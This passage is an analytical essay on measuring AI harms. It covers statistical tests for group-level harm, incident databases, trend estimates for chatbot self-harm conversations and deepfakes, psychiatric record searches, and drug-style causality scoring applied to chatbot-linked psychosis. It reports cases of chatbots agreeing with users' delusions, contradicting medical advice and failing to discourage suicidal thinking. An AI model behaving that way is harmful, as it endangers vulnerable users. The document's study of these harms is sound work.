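Disproportionality analysis compares products, while *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether a single system harms some groups of people more than others. Jessica Dai also led the 2026 proposal for aggregated individual reporting, and the 2025 paper supplies a statistical method for it.

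The method needs to know what share of the system's users each group makes up. If women over 65 are 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 25% of those who complain about its loan algorithm, the group is overrepresented 2.5-fold. The analyst chooses a factor β and tests two hypotheses for each group:

- Null hypothesis: the group's share of reports is at most β times its share of users.
- Alternative: the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users.

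Overrepresentation might mean that the group suffers more harm or that it complains more readily. By Bayes' rule,

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

Here the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. The method assumes that no group files more than b times the average number of reports per harm. A group overrepresented at least β-fold then has a relative risk of at least β/b. For example, if a group is overrepresented at least 1.75-fold and overreports at most 1.25-fold, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

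The reports can't show whether the limit holds. If the group might complain twice as readily as average, the same calculation gives a relative risk of at least 0.875, which is no evidence of extra harm.

The test must also account for repeated checking. Someone who runs an ordinary 5% test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues compare three tests designed for continuous checking, and the one they favor works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis.

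Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.75, so the null hypothesis allows it up to 17.5% of reports. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and uses a stake of 0.5. Each report from the group multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.175) = 1.41, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.91. If the group's true share is 17.5%, the gains and losses balance on average, and the chance of ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290.

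That limit lets the analyst test many groups at once. With 29 groups and a threshold of $290 for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%, however long the test runs. If the group sent 35% of the reports, the money would typically reach $290 after about 90 reports. The real test adjusts the stake as it goes, which usually makes the test faster.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

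Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β to 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With β at 3, it flagged the men after 80 reports, on April 5. Dai and colleagues suggest that the test could have found the pattern sooner than researchers did.

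The comparison somewhat favors the test, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis. They also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. The test identifies groups that report more harm but doesn't establish the cause, so it could have flagged young men only because they get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine.

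The mortgage experiment is closer to an AI system that makes decisions about people. It used 2019 data on 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were turned down despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated three patterns of complaints from rejected applicants. The table shows the betting test's average results, with the true relative risk of the first group it flagged.

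| Who complains | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a real disadvantage even when most complaints came from people whom the lender had more reason to reject. The theory doesn't guarantee this result. In the last pattern, some groups filed up to 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm, so with β at 1.8, the guaranteed relative risk is only 1.8/2.7 = 0.67. A faster test in the same paper failed under this pattern. With β at 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

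The number of reports needed also rises steeply as β increases. If two groups are harmed equally, the test will usually detect the larger one first, so it could take a long time to detect harm to a small group, even when that harm is severe.

### What AI incident databases lack

Disproportionality analysis would be difficult with the AI Incident Database mainly because its incidents, about 1,700 in all, cover so many systems and kinds of harm that most cells in the table would be empty or nearly so. The database's overall size is a smaller obstacle, since drug researchers use the method in databases with as few as 500 reports, according to the review.

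Suppose one chatbot accounts for 20 of 1,700 incidents, and a certain harm accounts for 34. The expected number of incidents involving both is 20 × 34/1,700 = 0.4. If the database has three, the PRR is 8.1, which passes the PRR rule. The lower end of the IC interval is just below 0, so the pair fails the IC rule. Whether the analyst flags the chatbot for this harm would depend on which rule they chose, and one more or one fewer news story could change the result.

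Counting news articles instead of incidents would inflate the totals and weaken the evidence. The database has more than four articles per incident, and 40 articles about one death still describe one case. FAERS has a milder version of this problem, as exact duplicates make up almost 1% of its reports.

Analysts also need to know which system and version each report is about. Maciejewski and colleagues found that fluoxetine, the active ingredient in Prozac, appears in FAERS under 378 names. Reports listed under "Prozac" alone included four cases of sexual dysfunction, a well-known side effect, and showed no significant signal. Combining all the names raised the count to 87 cases, 6.7 times the expected number.

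AI products have the same problem when several apps use one model, and the opposite problem when one app keeps its name through many models. If System X's 300 reports came in under 15 version names, with two self-harm reports for each, no version would reach the usual minimum of three reports. Pooling versions can also hide a fault. Suppose X's 300 reports all concern one bad version, and the product's other versions have 2,700 reports, 27 of them about self-harm. The pooled PRR would be 1.8, below the usual threshold of 2.

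The sequential test requires a known reference population, though not reports about other systems. Nobody outside a company like OpenAI knows the age and sex of its chatbot's users, and the mix may change within months. Dai and colleagues designed the test for records of individual experiences with a specific system. They exclude AI "accident catalogs", which focus on one-off, large-scale events. The people in news stories also may not resemble the people who would have complained.

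A bank or a hospital is in a much better position because it knows who its applicants or patients are. If it collected complaints about one AI system, it could run the sequential test on every new report without waiting for a national database.

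## Estimating how often harm occurs per use

Disproportionality analysis can't produce a rate of harm. Report counts alone can't show whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous, because the counts also change with how much people use chatbots and what share of harms gets reported.

Suppose reports about a chatbot rise sixfold in a year. Any row of this table would explain the rise.

| Use | Harm per use | Reporting fraction | Reports |
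|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 6 | × 1 | × 6 |
| × 6 | × 1 | × 1 | × 6 |
| × 3 | × 0.5 | × 4 | × 6 |

In the first row, the chatbot has become far more dangerous. In the last row, each use is half as dangerous, but the chatbot has three times as many users and journalists have started looking for cases.

Telling these apart also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, and a count of harms that doesn't depend on people reporting them, such as one made by checking a random sample of conversations. Dividing that count by exposure gives harm per use, and dividing the number of reports by that count gives the fraction of harms that get reported. A trend is easier to estimate than a rate, because a source that misses the same share of cases every year still shows whether cases are rising.

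### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues first make the analyst write down exactly what to count. Their SORT questions have four parts:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm.
- Risk event: the harm to be counted.
- Timeframe: the period to count it over.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. Each estimate falls into one of four tiers, and the weaker estimate sets the confidence of the result.

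| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, as with mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | Several sources each cover part of the question |
| 3 | Asking experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstaining | The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

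Abstaining counts as a finding because a government can learn from it which harms nobody can currently measure. If both trends are clear enough, they determine which of four trajectories the harm is on.

| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure is falling | Receding | Concentrating |

Driverless cars show the method working with good data. Crashes that companies had to report to the US road-safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the trajectory is Mitigating.

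Mengesha and colleagues work through five questions in detail but assigned a trajectory to only two, this one and one about self-harm. They abstained on wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, deepfake investment scams, and cyberattacks on large financial firms. Deliberate harms are especially hard to classify because attackers don't reveal how many people they target, and failed attempts usually go unreported.

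### The self-harm question

The self-harm question is how many conversations there are per calendar year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the thoughts or behavior or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025.

They first had a language model search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harms each matching incident described. It found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, for a total of two harms. For 2025, it found 12 matches, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

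Only six of the 12 concern individual people. Three describe safety tests that drew bad replies out of chatbots, and three describe a general problem rather than a particular event. Two of those last three account for almost the entire jump in the harm count, which rose at least 5,000-fold while individual cases tripled. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide.

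Mengesha and colleagues treat these counts as minimums, reasoning that the true number can't be lower than what the database records. I don't think the 2025 minimum is sound, because OpenAI's statement describes what users wrote, which measures exposure, rather than how the chatbot replied. Their own search procedure also requires abstaining when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. The OECD's monitor has a similar problem. It produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

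The floor hardly affects the result, because the main estimate is in the millions. It has three steps:

1. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Taking the US share as 18%, and scaling up for other chatbots by their share of web traffic, gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot and every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
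3. OpenAI's tests suggest that its default model gave undesirable replies about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these shares gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose about 1.7 times while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The trajectory is Mitigating, with medium confidence.

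### How certain is "Mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an uncertainty factor u, meaning the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. They set u to 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. Software then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. The final weights are 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

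With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method treats only the difference, about 69%, as classifiable and divides it between Mitigating and Escalating. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. Using the difference makes the classification more conservative when the direction of a trend is in doubt.

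A deeper problem is that the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rates, so dividing harm by exposure gives those failure rates back, averaged over the year. The user numbers affect only how much weight each month gets in that average. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore comes almost entirely from one company's tests of its own models. The simulation can't correct this, and it wrongly treats harm and exposure as independent.

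Yearly totals also don't show the changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations would have peaked at roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and fallen to about 130,000 in December, close to the January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

They also warn that ChatGPT may not be representative of other chatbots. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, who are heavy users of character chatbots. Character.AI, the largest such platform, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, so its failures would barely affect an estimate based on ChatGPT.

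### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025. The last two columns below compare the August and October versions of GPT-5. The test column is derived from OpenAI's published scores, and the final column gives the company's estimate for real conversations.

| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in test failures | Fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
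| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 94% | 80% |

If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people and 0.07% would be 560,000. Their messages contained possible signs of a crisis, but OpenAI didn't diagnose them, and the figures don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Some people would have had suicidal thoughts or psychosis in any given week even without a chatbot, and some of them may have received useful help.

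Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 630 users correctly and 999 incorrectly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, but doesn't give the detector's error rates in its post. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable with these, which seriously limits their use for measuring trends.

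An estimated rate depends as much on how the category is defined as on the detector. epocrates, a medical reference service, described an analysis that applied several definitions of mental health use to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The strictest definition, which required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, covered 0.21% of them, and the total depended almost entirely on which definition the researchers used.

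The failure rates need even more care than the prevalence figures. They come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million in the self-harm estimate are probably much too high. If real failure rates were a tenth of the test rates throughout, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trajectory would still be Mitigating.

That defense only works if the tests exaggerate equally for every model. The improvement in tests roughly matches the improvement in real use for suicide and self-harm, but the tests overstated the improvement for the other two categories. The comparison also leaves out GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used before GPT-5. In the self-harm estimate, failures fall by 87%, from 60% under GPT-4o to 8% by October 2025. But when clinicians compared the two models' answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found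 only 52% fewer undesirable answers. Harm per conversation probably fell, but perhaps by much less than estimated.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues tried to describe the course of a harm without quantifying it, using six phases modeled on an epidemic. A harm starts with no evidenced occurrence, becomes rare, expands rapidly and may then become "endemic", continuing at a steady, high level. If countermeasures work, it becomes endemic but mitigated, and eventually rare again. Each phase suggests a response, from watching for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits.

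The deepfake estimate used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. No one knows how many deepfakes people make, so the stars that users had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub stood in for exposure. A star works like a bookmark or a "like", and each one lost half its weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. Google searches for "deepfake" stood in for media attention.

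A statistical model predicted each month's incidents:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × search interest + log(star index)

Here t is time. Abraham and colleagues estimated a and the b values from the data, then looked for lasting shifts in the gap between actual and predicted incidents. They found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before the shift and 6.5 a month over the 43 months after it. They concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic and unmitigated.

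GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure. Someone who makes a deepfake with a phone app or a paid website may never visit GitHub, and a star from a curious student counts as much as one from a scammer who makes thousands of videos. Publicity can also increase both stars and incident reports. Abraham and colleagues accept that their phases describe reporting relative to tool availability, not the risk per deepfake.

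The date of the break isn't reliable either. It moves to February 2022 if stars lose half their weight in six or 12 months. Rerunning the analysis with the original 24 months puts it in September 2021, and a more sensitive search for shifts puts the main jump in January 2023. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023. The broader finding that the adjusted level was low in the early years and higher later holds under all of these changes.

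Using the star index as a stand-in for use matters most for recent months. In the more sensitive version, February to September 2025 had the most incidents of any period, at 13.2 a month, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes became less harmful per use or people kept starring projects they never used.

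Even the final label involved a judgment. Under the six-phase rules, the months since March 2022 count as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues called them unmitigated because they knew of no policy that had reduced the underlying risk. They did find a statistically significant drop after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But the database was recording about 0.3 incidents a month then, so they were comparing three-month periods with about one incident each.

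### Searching health records for harm

Both frameworks need substitutes for numbers that nobody collected. Active surveillance can supply some of those numbers from existing records. In medicine, these records include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so they provide the denominator and a comparison group. The FDA's Sentinel system, for example, sends a question to insurers and healthcare organizations, which run it on their own records and return summary results. Randomized trials exposed rofecoxib's heart risk, but a later analysis by Patadia and colleagues suggests that health records could have signaled it well before spontaneous reports did.

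Two groups have searched psychiatric records for harm linked to chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings like "ChatGBT". According to PsyPost, the search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read each note. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 cases).

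The second study looked only at psychosis. It covered December 2022 to April 2026 and searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (summarized in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026)). Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, reports that the researchers judged a chatbot to have worsened the symptoms of 28 patients, or 0.013%. It had amplified distorted beliefs that 18 of them already held, and seemed to have triggered symptoms in three who previously had none.

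The Danish rate of 0.07% looks five times as high, but it includes suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems. Counting only the 11 patients with worsened delusions gives 0.02%, fairly close to Vanderbilt's figure.

These searches found many cases that news coverage would probably have missed. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 news articles published since November 2022 on alleged psychiatric harm from chatbots. The articles described 36 separate cases, fewer than the 38 found in one Danish region. The OECD's monitor then logged the Danish study, with all 38 patients, as a single incident (OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026)).

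Records also allow comparisons between affected patients and other chatbot users, which reports don't. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 affected patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 patients (18%) whose records mentioned everyday chatbot use. This suggests that people in a first episode are more vulnerable. Clinicians may also question new patients more closely about what set off their symptoms, which would explain some of the difference.

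Health records also have a reporting fraction, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or the clinician asks. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks greater staff awareness explains part of the increase in such notes over time. He expects that many more cases went undetected.

The denominators are also wrong for a rate per use, since they include patients who never used a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for mental health. If the same share of Vanderbilt's patients did, the 28 cases would be 0.03% to 0.05% of those users. But the surveys covered the general public or existing chatbot users, and estimates for patients are largely missing, according to the German study. Clinics could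 produce them by asking every patient the same question about chatbot use.

### Searching conversations for harm

Developers know how many conversations take place and can check how their models reply, including when the user notices nothing wrong. Privacy is the main obstacle to checking these replies. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that offers one way around this. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations, and only for groups that reach a minimum size.

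This kind of analysis can reveal uses that nobody thought to search for and supply the exposure that SORT questions need. Estimating a harm rate also requires someone to check the software's judgments. In the earlier example with a million users, reviewers could read a sample of the 1,629 flagged cases and discover that only about 39% were real. Finding the 70 users the detector missed would be much harder, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would have about an even chance of containing none of them.

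Some dangerous conversations are also hard to recognize from any single message because, as OpenAI noted in a May 2026 update, signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. Checking individual replies would miss these conversations, as would relying on a summary that left out the details connecting the messages.

A study of harm per use would ideally link chat logs to health records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories. The comparison could show whether symptoms worsened after particular kinds of conversation, or whether patients turned to the chatbot because they were already getting worse. The study can't estimate a rate for chatbot users in general, because all its participants are already patients. Estimating that rate would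 require following a large group of users, most of whom never become ill.

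## Deciding whether the AI system caused the harm

The researchers who searched Danish psychiatric records had to judge whether a chatbot had harmed each patient. Drug-safety staff routinely make such judgments about medicines, a process called causality assessment. They ask separately whether a drug caused one patient's illness and whether it causes that illness in people generally.

A study can show that a drug raises a risk without showing whether it harmed a particular patient. The UK study of rofecoxib found that the drug raised the risk of major cardiovascular events by about 18%. On that estimate, 18 of every 118 such events among people taking the drug wouldn't have happened without it, but a doctor treating one of the 118 patients can't tell whether the drug caused that patient's event. A single patient can also provide strong evidence of a causal link before any statistics exist.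 *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) counts it among the strongest signs of such a link when a reaction stops after the patient quits the drug and returns after she restarts it.

### Judging a single case

Pharmacovigilance researchers call stopping the drug dechallenge and restarting it rechallenge. Both matter in the WHO-UMC system, which comes from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It has six categories:

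- Certain: the timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it eased after dechallenge and returned after rechallenge.
- Probable: the timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the event eased after dechallenge.
- Possible: the timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event.
- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and something else explains the event.
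- Conditional: the assessor is waiting for more information.
- Unassessable: the report has too little information, and nobody can get more.

Few reports contain the evidence needed to rate causality as "certain". Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found a positive rechallenge in 6,228 of 1,484,350 FAERS cases from 2024, or 0.4%. The other categories leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, note that the official guidance is deliberately inexplicit.

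The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, replaces this overall judgment with ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, lists the points for each answer.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
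| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
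| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

"Do not know" scores 0 on every question. A total of 9 or more means the drug was a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful cause.

Because missing information earns no points, a low score may reflect a poor record rather than a harmless drug. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had four assessors score 723 FAERS reports. The average total was 2.5. Questions 7, 8 and 9 scored 0 in every report, and question 2 scored 0 in 99% because the treatment dates were missing. Even a good record can still produce a score that is too low. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, studied children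 who had repeated fevers and low white-cell counts during chemotherapy. All the assessors thought the drugs were definitely responsible, but the cases scored below 9 points.

### How well do trained assessors agree?

Assessors who read the same report often disagree. The table below gives their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. LiverTox summarizes the Toronto and Spanish results. The other studies are by Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Brazil); Gallagher and colleagues (Liverpool); Mouton and colleagues (South Africa); and Ha and colleagues (led from Seoul).

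| Assessors | Cases | Naranjo | WHO-UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the scale's authors, Toronto | 63 | 0.64 to 0.71 | – |
| Seven researchers, Liverpool | 40 | 0.45 | – |
| Two reviewers of suspected liver injuries, Spain | 225 | 0.17 | – |
| A pharmacist and three trained students, Brazil | 44 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Four experienced assessors, South Africa | 48 | – | 0.61 |
| Three experts, study led from Seoul | 337 drug–event pairs | – | 0.76 |

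Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so these values are only roughly comparable. In South Africa, two assessors judged each case with the WHO-UMC system and chose the same category for 34 of the 48. The experts in the Seoul study needed practice to reach 0.76. They missed a target of 0.50 in their first trial, discussed their disagreements, and reached 0.64 in a second trial. They rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", and many of those were presumably easy to judge, since each report listed several suspected drugs.

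Gallagher and colleagues designed a flowchart to improve on the Naranjo scale, and reached a kappa of 0.48 on one set of cases and 0.60 on another. But when the South African assessors used the flowchart, their kappa was 0.27, well below their kappa with the looser WHO-UMC categories. Designers of a causality scale for AI should therefore have outsiders test it.

### Scoring an invented case

Suppose a 29-year-old man with no psychiatric history first uses a companion chatbot in March. By May he is talking to it six hours a night and sleeping three. He comes to believe that strangers are sending him instructions through traffic lights, and in his chat log, the chatbot agrees. In June his family takes away his phone and brings him to a hospital, where doctors prescribe an antipsychotic drug. The belief fades over three weeks, and he hasn't used a chatbot since. One of his aunts has schizophrenia.

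Doctors have published several detailed reports of delusions after heavy chatbot use, which might earn a point on question 1. But the delusions often had another possible cause. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot had told her that she wasn't crazy, but she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose doctors attributed his manic episode to drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who was told by a chatbot that she might have supernatural powers, but she arrived at the hospital with a fever after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia. The scale gives no point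 for inconclusive reports, so a strict assessor would score 0.

Timing is easier to establish than it usually is for drugs. In the log, the man's first message is from March and his first mention of traffic lights is from May, so question 2 scores 2 points.

Withdrawal, or dechallenge, is harder to interpret. The patient improved after losing his phone, but he started an antipsychotic at about the same time. As Hammad and colleagues note, nobody can properly assess dechallenge when a patient also receives treatment for the reaction. Delusions can also come and go without treatment. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was a kind of withdrawal test of the model's behavior, but it didn't show whether any user's health improved.

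Giving the patient the chatbot again to see whether the delusion returned would be unethical. If he went back to it himself and relapsed, that would count as a positive rechallenge. The Naranjo instructions also allow a "yes" without a test if the link is already well known and a test would be unethical, but the link between chatbots and delusions isn't that well established. A placebo test would have the same ethical problem, because it would mean giving a recovering patient a chatbot identical to the original but without the suspected fault.

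The alternative causes include sleep loss and the start of a psychotic illness that would have appeared anyway. His aunt's schizophrenia doesn't count, because the scale separates susceptibility factors from alternative causes. Sleep loss may not count either. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises blood pressure and is suspected of causing heart attacks. High blood pressure isn't an alternative cause there, because it may be how the drug causes the heart attacks. If the chatbot kept the man awake, his lack of sleep could be part of the harm it did. A strict assessor would still score −1 because of the possible psychotic illness, while a generous one might score 0 until doctors had finished investigating it.

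His delusion got stronger as he spent more hours using the chatbot. Hours of use are roughly comparable to the dose of a drug, but he chose his own hours, while a doctor usually sets a patient's dose. He may have used the chatbot more because he was getting worse.

What counts as objective evidence is also open to interpretation. The scale's instructions give a point if a qualified person directly observed the event, and a doctor saw his delusional state. However, the software in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) classes all psychiatric disorders as subjective symptoms, which earn no points. The chat log is objective evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it doesn't confirm that he was ill.

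| Question | Strict score | Generous score | Can anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | +1 | Yes, but assessors may disagree about whether they are conclusive |
| 2. Timing | +2 | +2 | Yes, from the log, unless early signs went unrecorded |
| 3. Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | No, because he also started treatment |
| 4. Renewed use | 0 | 0 | Unethical to test |
| 5. Other causes | −1 | 0 | Only in part |
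| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | Unethical to test |
| 7. Toxic level | 0 | 0 | No, because chatbots have no agreed equivalent |
| 8. Dose | 0 | +1 | Only in part, because illness can increase use |
| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | Yes, he had never used a chatbot |
| 10. Objective evidence | 0 | +1 | Yes, but the rules differ for psychiatric symptoms |
| Total | 1 (possible) | 5 (probable) | |

Both assessors followed the instructions but chose different categories. Better evidence could raise the score, but not to "definite". Questions 4, 6 and 7 account for 4 of the 13 points, leaving 9. A person with no earlier reaction also loses the point for question 9, so a first episode can't score above 8 unless the person returns to the chatbot and relapses.

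### Which came first?

Much of this score depends on whether the delusion started after the chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable or unwell are drawn to heavy chatbot use, which then makes them worse. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

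If the invented patient's delusion had also come first, question 2 would score −1 instead of +2. The strict total would fall to −2, rated "doubtful", and the generous total to 2, rated "possible". Doctors might not find the mistake in the log, because it starts with his first message. If he had stopped seeing his friends in February, only those friends could tell the doctors.

The answer also depends on what the assessor counts as the harm. A chatbot can't have caused a psychosis that began before the patient used it, but it could have made the psychosis worse or persuaded him to refuse treatment. Hammad and colleagues therefore want assessors to establish what happened to the patient before they consider the cause. In the Shah and Morrin case, for example, drugs may have set off the man's mania, but the chatbot also reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. An incident record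 with a single field for "cause" would leave out either the drugs or the chatbot.

### What news reports leave out

Even the basic questions about causation would be hard to answer from news coverage. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* covers 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide death. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles and a police or medical document in only one.

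These figures count articles, although the review's abstract calls them cases, so several of the 35 may describe the same death. They are more useful for showing what evidence journalists had.

| Needed to assess causation | Articles that lacked it |
|---|---|
| How long the person had used the chatbot | 32 of 61 |
| How intensively they used it | 31 of 61 |
| Time between chatbot use and the harm | 25 of 61 |
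| Mental health history | At least 38 of 71 |

Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. Most were careful with their wording (33 used "alleged" and only 5 said the chatbot "caused" the harm), but that doesn't help an assessor who needs to know whether the person was already ill. Lawsuits also influence what gets published. At least 42 articles mentioned one, and legal complaints often supply the chat excerpts that journalists quote. The family's lawyers have good reason to pick the most damaging passages.

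Suicide is an especially hard outcome to assess. Once someone has died, nobody can observe the effect of stopping the chatbot, so Naranjo questions 3 and 4 score zero. If the person also had another possible reason for suicide and no earlier reaction to a chatbot, the total can't exceed 4, even if the chatbot encouraged them in the logged conversation. The South African assessors had a similar difficulty with the Liverpool flowchart, which didn't make clear what to do when a patient had died.

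### Replay and ablation

With a complete chat log, investigators can run two tests that have no close equivalent for drugs, without exposing a patient to anything. Balendran and colleagues propose them as the AI versions of rechallenge and dechallenge. Investigators can replay the conversation on the same version of the system to see whether the error happens again. They can also do an ablation study, removing or replacing one component at a time to find out which one caused the error.

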